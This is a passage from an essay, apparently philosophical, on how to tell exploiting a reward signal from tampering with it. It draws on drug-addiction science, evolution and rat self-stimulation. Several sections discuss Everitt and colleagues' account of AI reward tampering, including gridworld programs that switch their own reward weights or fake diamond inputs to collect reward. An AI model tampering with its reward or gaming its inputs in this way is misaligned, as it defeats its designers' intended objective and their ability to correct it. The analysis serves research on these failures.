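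Even a clear fall in cotinine would be ambiguous. Infections can change how fast the liver breaks down drugs, so clearing the worms might lower cotinine without changing how much anyone smoked. Hagen and colleagues say their design can't separate the two explanations.

Genes offer another way to test whether nicotine kills worms, because men don't choose their genes. Roulette found that men who break down nicotine slowly, and so keep it in their blood for longer, had fewer worms, as expected if nicotine kills them. However, the result held only for the younger and older men. WSU News' *Medical marijuana* reports Hagen's own caution that nobody has directly shown that nicotine kills worms in people.

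Even if it does, people need not have evolved a taste for it, just as they benefit from aspirin without having evolved to seek it. The hypothesis requires that infection make drugs more attractive, and of these studies only the deworming trial tests this directly.

### Children and pregnant women

The hypothesis also predicts that people should avoid toxins when they are most vulnerable to them. Nicotine disrupts brain development, so children and pregnant women should use it least. Smokers usually have about 100 nanograms of cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, per millilitre of blood serum. In American data on 5,932 children aged 3 to 10, Hagen and colleagues found only 33 with more than 10 nanograms per millilitre, and secondhand smoke could account for those.

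Laws and parents keep tobacco from children but restrict caffeine less, and American children still drink very little coffee. Hagen and colleagues attribute this to taste, since children are more sensitive to bitterness than adults. That seems plausible. It is evidence that children have a defence against toxins, which defenders of mismatch can accept, but not that adults have an appetite for toxins.

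A recent test, *The Pleistocene transition to meat eating* (Hagen, 2025), used surveys of 3.7 million people in 67 low- and middle-income countries. After statistical adjustment, pregnant women had 16 per cent lower odds of using tobacco than other women, and breastfeeding women had 12 per cent lower odds. An independent analysis, *Tobacco Use Among 1 310 716 Women of Reproductive age* (Shukla, Kanaan and Siddiqi, 2021), found that 0.69 per cent of pregnant women smoked, compared with 1.09 per cent of other women.

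These differences fit the hypothesis, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people tell pregnant women not to smoke. In Hagen's data, marriage had a stronger association with tobacco use than pregnancy did. Married women had 24 per cent lower odds of using tobacco, while married men had 20 per cent higher odds. Marriage doesn't change how poisonous nicotine is, so custom must matter a good deal.

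Hagen now links the hypothesis to diet. When human ancestors began to eat more meat, perhaps 2 to 3 million years ago, they would have caught more diseases from animals while eating fewer plants that fight infection. Seeking out medicinal plants could have made up for this. There is evidence that people in North America used tobacco during the last ice age, but that is far too late to show what early meat-eaters did.

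Sullivan and Hagen accept part of the mismatch explanation. In *Psychotropic substance-seeking* (2002), they write that a habit that once helped may no longer do so, and that the idea of mismatch needs to allow for a past rich in drugs. They and Nesse both think that old drugs have new effects in modern conditions, but they disagree about whether seeking the drugs was ever useful.

### Why hosts feed cuckoos

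Long exposure does not guarantee a good defence. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the chick usually throws out the host's eggs or young. Reed warblers often recognise a cuckoo's egg and get rid of it, but once a cuckoo chick hatches, they feed it as their own, even though it looks nothing like a reed warbler.

Dawkins and Krebs tried to explain this contrast in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). They pointed out that two species in conflict often have different amounts at stake. A rabbit runs for its life, while the fox chasing it runs only for its dinner, so selection for speed is stronger in rabbits. They called this the life-dinner principle. A cuckoo chick dies if it isn't fed, whereas a reed warbler that feeds one loses a brood but may be able to breed again.

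*101 evolutionary arms races and life* (2013) reports a comparison between the host of a parasitic chick and a heroin addict who knows that the drug is killing him but can't stop. The chick's bright gape and loud begging may be a supernormal stimulus that the host cannot resist. But this does not explain why hosts have not evolved to resist it.

Richard Dawkins later added the rare-enemy effect. Every cuckoo alive today descends from cuckoos that fooled a host, but many of a warbler's ancestors never met a cuckoo. If a defence is a burden every year and helps only in the few years when a cuckoo turns up, selection may not favour it. In *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, McLean, Herberstein and Kokko describe the two principles as being in a tug of war.

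Britton (2009) used a mathematical model in *Evolution in a host-parasite system* to show how one defence can make another not worth having. In a hypothetical example, cuckoos lay in 20 per cent of warbler nests, and a pair of warblers raises four young in a normal nest and none in a nest with a cuckoo chick. Warblers that desert cuckoo chicks can start again late in the season and raise 0.5 young on average, but they also desert 2 per cent of their own broods by mistake, which reduces the average from a normal nest by 0.08 young.

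| Do the warblers already reject eggs? | Nests with a cuckoo chick | Gain per nest from deserting cuckoos | Loss per nest from mistakes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 20% | 0.100 | 0.064 | +0.036 |
| Yes, 80% of cuckoo eggs | 4% | 0.020 | 0.077 | −0.057 |

By Britton's reasoning, deserting cuckoo chicks benefits warblers only if they don't already reject most cuckoo eggs. Once they reject most of the eggs, cuckoo chicks are rare, and warblers that feed whatever is in the nest leave more young than those that desert. Britton calls this strategy-blocking.

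The model also accounts for an exception, the superb fairy-wrens of Australia, which fail to recognise cuckoo eggs but sometimes desert the chicks. They have a longer breeding season and their eggs hatch sooner, so they have a better chance of raising another brood. For some hosts, no defence may be worthwhile. National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes “meh”* describes an apparent example, the Cape bulbul in South Africa.

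A simpler explanation is that some hosts have not had enough time to evolve defences. Dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs that look quite unlike their own, perhaps because cuckoos began to use their nests only recently. Specialists call this evolutionary lag, as opposed to an equilibrium in which further defence would do the host more harm than good. The mismatch explanation of drug use also relies on evolutionary lag.

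Strategy-blocking might explain how reward circuits stayed vulnerable even if Sullivan and colleagues are right about the past. If bitter taste and the liver stopped most plant toxins, large doses would rarely have reached the brain, and changes to the reward circuit itself might have done more harm than good. Injecting a drug bypasses those earlier defences. This explanation is an analogy with birds, and testing it would require a model of drugs and measurements of the harm such changes would do.

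The analogy is also limited, because selection made cuckoos better at exploiting hosts but did not make wild coca better at pleasing people. Growers did that by breeding drug plants for potency, and chemists have gone further. A grower can make a plant noticeably more potent within a lifetime, which is far too short for people to evolve resistance.

### The cost of a safer circuit

The most obvious way to protect a reward circuit is to make it respond less, but then it would also respond less to food. Berridge's dopamine-depleted rats would have been hard to addict to anything, but they also never ate voluntarily. With a milder version of the same change, an animal might miss a little food every day in return for protection against a drug it might never encounter.

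A better defence would block drugs and let natural signals through, but the way cells communicate makes this difficult. Sullivan and colleagues explain that bodies regulate themselves with small amounts of simple molecules, which is efficient but leaves the system open to anything that resembles them. A receptor has to be accessible to its normal messenger. Morphine works because it fits the receptor for the body's own opioids, so a mutation that kept morphine out could easily keep the body's opioids out too.

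Some of these receptors are also very old and serve many functions. The family that nicotine acts on is about a billion years old, and most animals have it. Changing such a receptor to keep nicotine from binding could disrupt muscles, attention and the gut.

Reward circuits may have no workable defence against electrodes. Neurons use changes in voltage to carry signals, so a suitable current will make them fire. A neuron that didn't respond to such changes would be protected from electrodes but unable to carry signals.

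### The defences that exist

Animals have several defences against toxins, and most of them act on a swallowed drug before it reaches the brain. The first is bitter taste. Humans have about 25 kinds of bitter receptor but only three genes for detecting sweet and savoury tastes, because toxins are much more varied than nutrients. According to Hagen and Tushingham, all common plant drugs taste bitter.

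If the animal swallows the toxin anyway, the lining of the gut can break it down or keep it out of the blood. Nausea and vomiting get rid of some of the rest, and the animal learns to avoid the food that caused them. In a classic experiment, rats learned to avoid a new food after a single bout of nausea, but not after a single bad experience of another kind. Toxins that enter the blood from the gut pass through the liver, and the blood-brain barrier, a tightly sealed layer of cells, then keeps most of what remains out of the brain.

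These defences evidently work on nicotine. A light cigarette, which delivers about 0.6 milligrams, can make a beginner sweat and feel dizzy and sick, and 4 to 8 milligrams often causes vomiting. But smokers get used to small doses, which are enough to affect dopamine. Smoke also enters the blood through the lungs, so it reaches the brain without first passing through the gut and liver. Injection bypasses the gut and liver too, as well as the tongue. An electrode bypasses all these defences, including the blood-brain barrier.

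Tolerance is a different kind of response, in which the body and brain adapt to repeated use so that the same dose has less effect. It may protect people from doses that would kill a beginner, but it is a poor defence against addiction because users can make up for it by taking more. Hagen and colleagues add that it is hard to tell which changes in a long-term user's brain are adaptations to the drug and which are damage from it.

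### Does selection remove animals that fake their own reward?

Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about animal suffering, argues that natural selection does remove these vulnerabilities when it can. Most animals don't fake their reward signals because they can't work out how, but some will do so by accident, for example by coming across a drug. If the drug is common enough where they live, Tomasik expects evolution eventually to favour animals that don't find it very rewarding.

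The first part fits the experiments. Rats don't need to understand an electrode to work for stimulation from it, but someone has to implant it first. The fact that wild animals seldom stimulate their own reward circuits is therefore weak evidence that they could resist doing so.

The second part is reasonable, but it needs more conditions than Tomasik gives. Animals must differ genetically in how rewarding they find the drug, those that like it most must leave fewer young, and finding the drug less rewarding must not make animals worse at seeking food. Selection might also act on taste or digestion instead of the reward circuit. An animal that dislikes the taste of a plant, or breaks down its toxin quickly, can keep a reward circuit that would respond strongly to the pure drug. The enzyme evidence supports selection of this kind, but it does not show that any population's reward circuits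 became less sensitive to a drug because its ancestors often encountered it. Researchers could test this by comparing closely related animals with and without a long history of exposure, delivering the drug straight into the blood so that taste and digestion made no difference.

Tomasik also suggests that boredom and diminishing returns keep animals from pursuing one source of reward until they die. A full gut limits eating in this way, but an artificial reward such as hypothalamic stimulation may not produce the signals this protection depends on. Olds's rat with a septal electrode did eventually stop pressing the lever, though, so some limits must lie in the brain itself.

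## Can the line be drawn without evolutionary history?

Accounts of how reward circuits evolved are partly guesswork, so it would be convenient to separate exploiting reward from tampering with it without relying on that history. Simpler criteria depend on how strong the reward signal is, how new the stimulus is, whether the stimulus does harm, what the animal knows, or whether the reward reaches the brain through the senses.

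### Strength, novelty and harm

Cocaine raises dopamine in the striatum much more than sugar does, and an electrode can raise the signal as far as the experimenter likes. One could therefore set a limit, perhaps the strongest signal any natural reward produces, and call everything above it tampering.

But a wire can also produce a weak signal. When Conover and Shizgal turned their pulses down, rats preferred sugar, and the laser that Steinberg and colleagues used did not fully make up for missing sugar. If strength were the criterion, an electrode would stop tampering once its current fell below the limit, even though it would still be firing neurons that no food had excited. A signal's strength may determine how much an animal's behaviour changes, but we can learn little from it about how the signal arose.

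The novelty criterion works better for electrodes, which have no parallel in any animal's evolutionary past, and it helps to explain why animals have no defence against them. But many new things are harmless to the reward system. Potatoes were new to Europeans in the sixteenth century, and eating them for pleasure was not tampering. If Sullivan and colleagues are right that our ancestors regularly ate plants containing certain drugs, those drugs would not count as tampering under the novelty criterion, however directly they act on the brain.

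Most people care about the question because of harm, but harm depends on too much besides the reward to draw the line. For example, whether self-stimulating rats starved depended on how long they could get food each day. One of Heath's patients benefited from his electrode, which helped keep him awake. Harm can also come from a reward system that nobody has altered. A dog that drinks antifreeze because it tastes sweet may die even though its tongue and brain are working as they always have.

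### Knowledge and intent

"Tampering" suggests someone who knows what they are interfering with. Portenoy's patient knew that a device was producing her sensations and tried to increase its current. Olds's first rat also sought current from an electrode, but it did not know that it had a brain or that a wire was in it. If tampering required knowledge, only the woman would be tampering.

A test based on knowledge would also count some people as tampering with reward when they are only exploiting it. A neuroscientist who orders cheesecake to raise her dopamine knows and intends this effect, but the sugar reaches her reward circuits through her tongue and gut, as it would for anyone else.

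Everitt and colleagues do not impose this requirement even on computer programs. They say a program has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. They leave open whether finding such an event takes advanced reasoning about causes, and remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". On their account, then, a learner that builds no model can still tamper with its reward.

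### Is it only a difference of degree?

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu doubt that any principled line separates drugs from other pleasures. In *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, Savulescu (2010) points out that people become addicted to gambling, sugar, sex and the internet as well as to heroin, alcohol and nicotine. All of these involve the reward system. Heroin may activate it more powerfully than sugar does, but Savulescu sees "differences in degree, not kind". People addicted to drugs respond to cues and may want the drug without liking it, but Savulescu thinks the same is true of every other addiction.

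Foddy and Savulescu argue that any strong reward can change the brain in the same way as a drug, if not to the same extent, so brain changes in drug users don't prove that drugs are special. On their "liberal view", addictive desires are simply strong, regular appetites. They also distrust users' claims of helplessness. As *Pleasure and Addiction* explains, a user who admits to taking drugs for enjoyment invites more blame than one who claims to have lost control. Most users also quit by age 35, and many change their habits for ordinary reasons such as pregnancy.

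Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose view Savulescu was criticising, replied that drug users can go through withdrawal, with severe pain, shaking and even delusions. Nobody suffers like this from going a long time without driving too fast. Withdrawal distinguishes heroin from speeding, but it would be a poor test of tampering, because cocaine causes little of it.

Foddy and Savulescu were writing about whether addiction is a disease and whether addicts act freely, not about tampering. Their argument is strong against any criterion based only on a reward's effects, such as the intensity of the desire or the changes in the brain. It is weaker against a criterion based on how the reward signal arose. Similarly, whether a banknote is a forgery depends on how it was made, even if it buys the same groceries as a real one.

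Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, take roughly this position about desire. They agree that addictive desires are similar in nature to many that other people have, but argue that people acquire addictive desires differently, which affects how strong they are.

### Rewards that bypass the senses

Roy Wise described one such difference in *Brain reward circuitry* (2002). Natural rewards act on the brain's motivational circuits through the five senses and a chain of neurons, while electrical stimulation and drug injections activate the circuits directly. Wise called the latter "unsensed incentives" and was mainly interested in using them to map the circuits, since a brain site where a drug injection or a current is rewarding is probably part of the circuitry or connected to it.

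This criterion for tampering avoids the problems above. It applies to weak currents as well as strong ones, to harmless stimulation, to ancient drugs and to rats that know nothing about their brains. It also counts the electrode as tampering, but not the gull's giant egg or the cheesecake.

Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, explain why it might matter that a reward bypasses the normal process. They imagine an animal that has to find out which foods are good for it. It could form beliefs about each food and work out what to eat, but it would be simpler for good foods to create desires directly, without any beliefs. For this, the animal needs a running average of how good each food has been:

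new average = old average + (value of this sample − old average) / number of samples

One system in the animal's brain computes the change in the average and sends it as a signal to a second system, which controls eating. The signal does not specify a food, so the second system assigns it to whatever the animal is eating when the signal arrives and adjusts the desire for that food.

Suppose the animal has eaten four berries with an average value of 5, and a fifth is also worth 5. The signal should be (5 − 5)/5 = 0, so the desire for berries stays at 5. If a chemical in the fifth berry adds 2 to the signal, the desire rises to 7, although this berry was no better than average. Holton and Berridge identify the signal with dopamine and think addictive drugs have this effect. The animal comes to want the drug regardless of the pleasure or benefit it brings, and because the desire is not based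 on a belief, learning that the drug is bad does not remove the desire.

They support the account with experiments by Cindy Wyvell. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar and separately learned that a sound meant free sugar. Wyvell then injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into some of the rats' brains and tested all the rats without sugar. With no sound playing, the drugged rats pressed no more than the others. When the sound came on, they pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50 per cent more than rats that had heard the sound without the drug. The effect ended when the sound did. A change in the rats' beliefs about sugar probably doesn't explain this, since beliefs would not normally appear and disappear with a sound.

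Holton and Berridge use this account to divide Savulescu's list in two. Addictive drugs "short-circuit" the dopamine system. Gambling, shopping and sex, as far as anyone knows, do not, so an addiction to one of them must have begun with something the person enjoyed or the dopamine system registered as beneficial. The craving can later be just as hard to control and can outlast the enjoyment. Because their criterion is whether something interferes with the dopamine system, Holton and Berridge add that sugar, and perhaps cannabis, may belong with gambling even though they are substances.

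This is a good answer to Foddy and Savulescu, because similar cravings can have different origins. But it needs a way to tell whether a reward has interfered with the system or merely activated it, and signals from the gut make that difficult.

### Rewards from the gut

Mice will lick an empty spout if each lick sends sugar straight into their stomachs. The review *Learning of food preferences* reports that this works with sucrose and glucose but not with fructose. In a later experiment, mice pressed a lever for sucrose delivered in the same way, and the infusions activated their dopamine neurons. The mice could not have tasted or smelled this sugar, but a mouse's gut detects sugar, as it does at every ordinary sweet meal. The infused sugar was as unsensed as an injection of cocaine only if we count just the five senses.

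The obvious fix is to count the gut as a sense. The traditional five senses are not a complete list, and nerves in the gut respond to nutrients much as cells on the tongue respond to sweetness. Many of the gut's signals travel through the vagus, a nerve that connects the internal organs to the brain. In the lever experiment, cutting a branch of the vagus that serves the liver stopped the sugar from activating the dopamine neurons. The mice then pressed the lever less but did not stop, so the signals must have other routes too.

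In 2018, Han and colleagues made the repair much harder to apply. In *A Neural Circuit for Gut-Induced Reward*, they used light to activate the vagal sensory neurons that run from a mouse's gut. When they activated those on the right side, the mice worked for the light and came to prefer flavours and places that had accompanied it. The light also triggered dopamine release from the substantia nigra, a midbrain region next to the ventral tegmental area. *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* notes that activating the neurons on the left had no comparable effect, even though they serve the same organ.

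The light acted on a sensory nerve, and the signal then reached the dopamine neurons through a relay in the brainstem, passing from neuron to neuron as Wise says natural rewards do. If tampering means bypassing the senses, and the gut is a sense, these mice were not tampering. But they were working for a laser that imitated a meal, which seems very close to what Olds's rats did. It would be odd if using an electrode stopped counting as tampering once someone moved it a few centimetres down the nerve.

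A defender of the criterion could answer that the light still skipped a step, because the nerve is normally set off by a nutrient in the gut and here it was not. Perhaps a reward bypasses the senses whenever it enters the chain after the cells that first detect something in the world or the body. This rule classifies the laser as tampering, but it also classifies cochlear implants that way, since they use electrodes to stimulate the nerve from the ear when the cells that would normally detect sound are damaged or missing. Someone who enjoys hearing a friend's voice through an implant is not tampering with reward, even though the reward began with electrodes stimulating a sensory nerve. Unlike the laser, which fires the nerve when there is no food, the implant fires it when there is a sound to hear.

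Drawing the line at the detecting cells would not help much either. Saccharin sets off the sweet-sensing cells of the tongue, so it does not bypass them. A laser aimed at the same cells would set them off just as well without sugar, and we could not tell from this criterion whether the laser belongs with saccharin or with the electrode.

A recent experiment makes the line harder to draw, because it suggests that drug reward depends partly on a sensory nerve. In *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events*, Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues (2026) cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm in mice. These mice ate about as much as mice with an intact nerve when food was freely available, but they worked less for it once each reward required five lever presses instead of one. They also responded less to drugs. Mice with an intact nerve came to prefer the side of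 a box where they had received cocaine, while ten mice with a cut nerve showed no significant preference. With amphetamine, the cut weakened the preference at 1 milligram per kilogram but not at 2.

The same operation also abolished the preference for a place where mice had used a running wheel, which puts nothing in the gut, so the result does not show that mice sense cocaine through the gut. Onimus and colleagues think that constant activity in the nerve keeps the dopamine system responsive, and that a larger dose of amphetamine can make up for the loss of that activity. If they are right, cocaine still acts on dopamine directly but needs the dopamine system to be working properly. Even so, it is too simple to say that natural rewards depend on the senses and drugs do not.

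The comparison between the laser and the implant suggests a better version of the criterion, which is that a signal is suspect if it lacks the right kind of cause, wherever it enters the chain. Holton and Berridge rely on something like this when they describe a signal that does not come from the food "in the standard way" and call addiction a malfunction. But they do not define the standard way. They describe how a flexible system of desires might usefully work, and deny that they are giving an evolutionary account.

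### What the designer expected

The designers of an artificial system can specify the right kind of cause themselves. Everitt and colleagues rely on this in their 2021 account of reward tampering. They start from the whole process that gives a program its reward, which includes a reward function that turns information into a number, whatever supplies that information, and sometimes a way for users to correct the function. They divide tampering with this process into two kinds.

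Reward-function tampering occurs when a program influences its reward function by breaking any of the conditions the designer assumed would hold. The designer hopes that under these conditions the function will match, or come to match, the intended one. The conditions usually include that the program leaves the function's code alone and does not manipulate the feedback used to train it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a program pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Its reward is

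reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. The two values start out swapped, but the program can correct them by visiting a square that represents the user. Two other squares switch a and b between 1 and −1 when the program steps on them. The designer assumes that the program will neither avoid the user nor step on those two squares. With the intended settings, one diamond and one rock in the goal area earn 1 − 1 = 0. If the program switches both settings to 1, they earn 2, so it earns the most by doing that and then collecting everything.

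Nothing in the grid itself makes this tampering, since the same squares could be a legitimate part of a game in which players choose what to score points for. Everitt and colleagues accept this. They say that one cannot identify reward-function tampering from a standard mathematical description of the environment, which lists the possible situations, actions and rewards. One also has to know which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which conditions the designer had in mind.

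In the second kind, input tampering, the program leaves the reward function alone but feeds it misleading information. A reward function relies on some relationship between its inputs and what is really there. That relationship can vary somewhat, since a robot that turns its head will see different things, but the program tampers if it pushes the relationship outside the range the designer intended. In another version of the grid, the program can add fake diamonds to its own view, as if it had taped pictures to its camera lens. The fake diamonds move with the program, so it can fill its view with them, walk to the goal area and collect the reward.

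Everitt and colleagues first say that reward tampering excludes gaming, but later call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming" because it gives misleading input to a function that is still intact. The two statements are compatible if the exclusion applies only to gaming that changes no part of the process, as with the boat program in the gridworld.

This account can handle the laser and the implant, at least for machines. If a designer intended a robot's reward function to respond to sounds, a replacement microphone would preserve that relationship, while a device that imitated applause in an empty room would break it, even if both plugged into the same socket. The account also doesn't depend on how strong the reward is or whether the program understands what it is doing.

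### Whose expectations apply to a rat?

Everitt and colleagues seem right to class the rat's electrode and pleasure-giving drugs as reward-function tampering, but their definition as it stands does not support this. It requires that a designer's assumptions be violated, and nobody designed the rat's reward circuits. Input tampering raises the same problem. They give virtual reality as a real example because people use it partly to fool their own reward functions. A headset changes the relationship between what people see and what is there, but so does a painting or a film, and no designer set a limit on how much that relationship may change.

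The rat has no expectations about its dopamine neurons, so it cannot supply the missing ones. The experimenter's expectations lead to the wrong answer. Once Olds had found that stimulation was rewarding, he built experiments around it and expected the lever to deliver current. By that standard, the setup was working as intended when the rat pressed and the current flowed, and it would have failed if a wire had broken.

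Defining tampering instead by the conditions that usually hold for animals of that kind would make the answer depend on how many other animals are doing the same thing. An electrode would be abnormal because most rats have no wires in their brains. If a laboratory implanted electrodes in every rat alive, stimulation would become normal, and each rat would no longer count as tampering, even though nothing in its own brain had changed. Most adults in many countries drink coffee, and that has no bearing on how caffeine acts on them. Nor does rarity show that something is tampering, since a wild animal may find honey only once in its life.

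Another possibility is that the right conditions are those in which the reward signal tracks what is good for the animal. This fits the implant, which helps its owner respond to real sounds. But it brings back the problems with using harm as the test. A dog's attraction to antifreeze would count as a failure of its reward system, as would any animal's attraction to something sweet that was bad for it, and the line between exploiting reward and tampering with it would disappear. Heath's patient with narcolepsy raises the opposite problem, because the stimulation did him some good.

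Natural selection has no expectations, so it cannot directly replace a designer. But selection preserved reward circuits under particular past conditions, and those conditions could serve in place of a designer's assumptions. Not all of them can count, because the ancestors of today's Europeans had neither syringes nor potatoes. To count injecting drugs as tampering without also counting eating potatoes, we have to pick out the conditions that help explain why selection preserved the circuits.

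## How does a selected-effect criterion draw the line?

Philosophers of biology developed a theory to explain what it means to say that a part of the body is *for* something, and this theory identifies which past conditions matter. Applying a criterion for tampering based on it requires knowing how selection shaped the reward circuit and how the animal learned the behaviour.

### What hearts are for

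A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. According to the selected-effects theory, this is because pumping explains why hearts exist. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more young than those whose hearts pumped badly, and the noise made no difference.

Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, sets out a version of the criterion that many philosophers would accept. A thing has function F if earlier things of its kind did F, a selection process favoured those that did F over competitors that did not, and these facts help explain why the thing exists today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes a stricter definition by Karen Neander, which covers only organs and other traits that natural selection favoured because of what they did for an animal's ancestors.

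This theory allows for malfunction. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, because a heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, not on what it can do now. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) accepts the odd consequence that if molecules came together by chance to form an exact copy of you, the copy's heart would pump, but pumping would not be its function, because that heart would have no history. Millikan replies that nothing nearly so complex has ever arisen by chance.

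Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, applies the theory to rats that vigorously stimulate the dopamine neurons in their own midbrains. Garson writes that neuroscientists would not generally call self-stimulation a function of that region, but a by-product, like a nose's ability to hold up glasses.

The theory also avoids a problem with using novelty as the test, which is that an effect can be ancient without being a function. The heart's noise, for example, is as old as its pumping. Even if Sullivan and colleagues are right that our ancestors often ate plants containing drugs, the drugs' action on reward circuits could still be a by-product. It would be a function only if animals left more young because their circuits responded to drugs. Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan propose something like this for nicotine, as a defence against intestinal worms. If they are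 right, nicotine might be an exception.

### Normal conditions

Millikan calls the conditions that helped a trait's ancestors perform its function Normal conditions. For the heart, these include intact arteries and enough oxygen. *Explanation in Biopsychology* says the capital N is a reminder that Normal does not mean average. Most little fish are eaten by bigger fish, but being eaten never helped a little fish leave descendants, so it is average for them but not Normal.

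This answers the case of a laboratory that puts an electrode in every rat alive. Stimulation would become average but not Normal, because no current in the brain helped any ancestor of these rats survive or breed. The answer could change, because functions change over time. The ancestors of penguins used their forelimbs to fly, but flight is no longer the function of a penguin's flippers. If the laboratory bred only from the rats that pressed hardest for stimulation, over many generations, the response to current would eventually help explain why the rats had the circuits they did.

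Normal conditions include the kinds of input a system takes. Millikan's *Biofunctions* uses the example of a washing machine, whose makers meant it to receive water, detergent, dirty clothes and household current, each in its proper place. If someone pours in hot water from a bucket, you can't tell whether this is an ordinary way to use the machine by examining it; you have to know what the makers intended. Millikan points out that living things don't come with instructions about their inputs. She makes this point about a different notion of function, one that describes how a system works and ignores why it exists. But it also applies to a rat's brain, which will respond to a current whether or not current is a proper input. The rat's history of selection can settle whether it is, as the makers' intentions do for the washing machine's inputs.

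We also have to decide how broadly to describe an input. The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses fruit flies that evolve thick skins after many generations of heat. The skins would keep out cold in the same way, so Sober describes their function as insulation, not just protection from heat. Millikan agrees, and recommends always using the most general description that fits how a trait works. By this rule, a gut that digests Fritos and Coke is doing what guts evolved to do, because it handles their starch, fat and sugar as it would in any other food. The same was true of potatoes when they were new to Europe.

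Electrode stimulation does not meet the criterion, even when the selected function of reward circuits is described very generally. These circuits helped animals because dopamine release depended on what the tongue, gut, eyes and other sense organs had detected. When current fires the neurons, dopamine release no longer depends on what those organs detect.

The criterion requires only the Normal conditions that concern how the reward signal arises. These make up the normal route, which runs from what the senses detect, through the evaluator, to the signal. Requiring every Normal condition would be too strict. Sitting on an egg helps a gull only if the egg is alive, and a taste for sweetness helps a rat only if sweet things contain energy. A plaster egg and saccharin each lack one of these conditions, so the stricter test would count both as tampering.

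### Functions that come from learning

Artiga imagines a rat called Eric in a box where pressing a lever brings food whenever a light is on. Rats did not evolve to press levers, but Eric presses this one by chance and gets food. After several more lucky presses, he presses it whenever the light comes on.

This process resembles natural selection. Eric tries various behaviours, and the ones that bring food recur more often. Eric now presses the lever because doing so brought food, and would be doing somersaults instead if those had brought the food. Artiga concludes from this that pressing the lever acquires a function.

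Garson extends the theory to such cases by defining a trait's function as whatever it did that helped it reproduce more than its competitors or outlast them. Outlasting matters because connections between neurons don't reproduce. Some last and others disappear, sometimes because they compete. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. This doesn't happen if both eyes are covered, so lack of use alone can't explain it. The connections from the open eye must be driving out the others.

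Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, describe how reward might select connections in the brain. Suppose a rat finds red things it can eat and blue things it can't. One connection in its brain makes it try to eat red things, and another makes it try to eat blue things. Only the first leads to food, so the brain keeps it and loses the second. Garson and Papineau think it plausible that dopamine selects connections by strengthening those that were active when it arrived.

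Critics object that this version of the theory gives functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson at first replied that rocks don't affect one another's chances of lasting, whereas competing connections do. The critics then gave the example of rocks in a tumbler, which grind each other down. In a later paper, Garson accepts that the theory needs revising. The dispute has little bearing on lever pressing, because a rat can't press a lever and do somersaults at the same time, so its behaviours do compete.

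Millikan explains new functions without extending selected-effect theory to things that don't reproduce. A chameleon's colour-changing mechanism has the function of matching the skin to the background. If the chameleon sits on a yellow leaf, its yellow skin has the derived function of hiding it there, even if no earlier chameleon turned that shade. Learned behaviours could get their functions from the learning mechanism in the same way. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* takes up this alternative to Garson's theory.

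Both accounts lead to the same answer for a lever that brings food, but Garson and Papineau argue that drugs are different. The learning mechanism evolved to produce behaviour that brings biological rewards such as food. Taking cocaine brings no such reward, so it can't derive a function from that mechanism, but the behaviour persists because it raises dopamine. Garson and Papineau conclude that a "rogue" selection mechanism, an accidental by-product of the normal one, gives drug-seeking a function of its own.

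The criterion for tampering depends only on the causal claim that drug-taking persists because it raises dopamine. A reader can accept that claim even if they find it strange to call raising dopamine a function of drug-taking.

### The two steps

The selected-effect criterion combines this theory of function with the account of tampering by Everitt and colleagues. They define tampering by the conditions that a designer assumed would hold. The criterion replaces the designer's assumptions with the history of selection, and has two steps:

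1. **The route.** How did the reward signal arise on the occasions that led selection to preserve the circuit?
2. **The reinforcement.** Which effect of the behaviour explains why the signal strengthened it?

A behaviour tampers with reward if the reward signal strengthened it because the behaviour changed that signal by a route other than the normal one. It exploits reward if the evaluator processed the cue through the normal route, even if the cue was false or excessive.

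Garson and Papineau come close to this when they write that drugs "short-circuit" normal reinforcement. But they use drugs as an example in an argument about what functions are, and they do not define tampering.

The criterion has to mention the route by which a behaviour changes the reward signal, because every reinforced behaviour changes it somehow. Eating a fig raises dopamine, which strengthens the habit of eating them. Garson and Papineau make a similar point about their rogue mechanism, which they think operates even when an animal is eating normally. A mechanism that reinforces behaviour because it brings food and one that reinforces it because it releases dopamine will usually reinforce the same behaviour. They differ only when something releases dopamine without food. So we have to ask how pressing a lever raised a rat's dopamine, rather than whether the rat pressed it "for the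 dopamine".

Experimenters can often find out what reinforced a behaviour by removing one of its effects at a time. When Olds and Milner turned off the current, rats with septal electrodes could still press the lever but soon pressed it much less, so the current had kept them pressing. The same method would work for a drink that contained both sugar and cocaine, as Coca-Cola did in its early years. If people kept drinking it without the sugar but gave it up without the cocaine, the cocaine would explain the habit.

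The question about reinforcement also separates an animal that tampers from one whose brain someone else has tampered with. In the experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, one group of rats got the laser between trials, unrelated to their visits to the sugar port. The experimenters interfered with these rats' reward signals, but the rats' visits were not tampering. A rat's first press on a live lever isn't tampering either, because the current has not yet reinforced anything.

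### Applying it to six cases

| Case | How the signal arises | By the normal route? | What reinforces the behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster egg | The gull's senses detect a large, rounded object | Yes | Contact with the object | Exploiting, with a false cue |
| Saccharin | The tongue detects sweetness | Yes | The sweet taste | Exploiting, with a false cue |
| Sugary drink | The tongue and gut detect sugar | Yes | The taste and the sugar | Exploiting, with an intense real cause |
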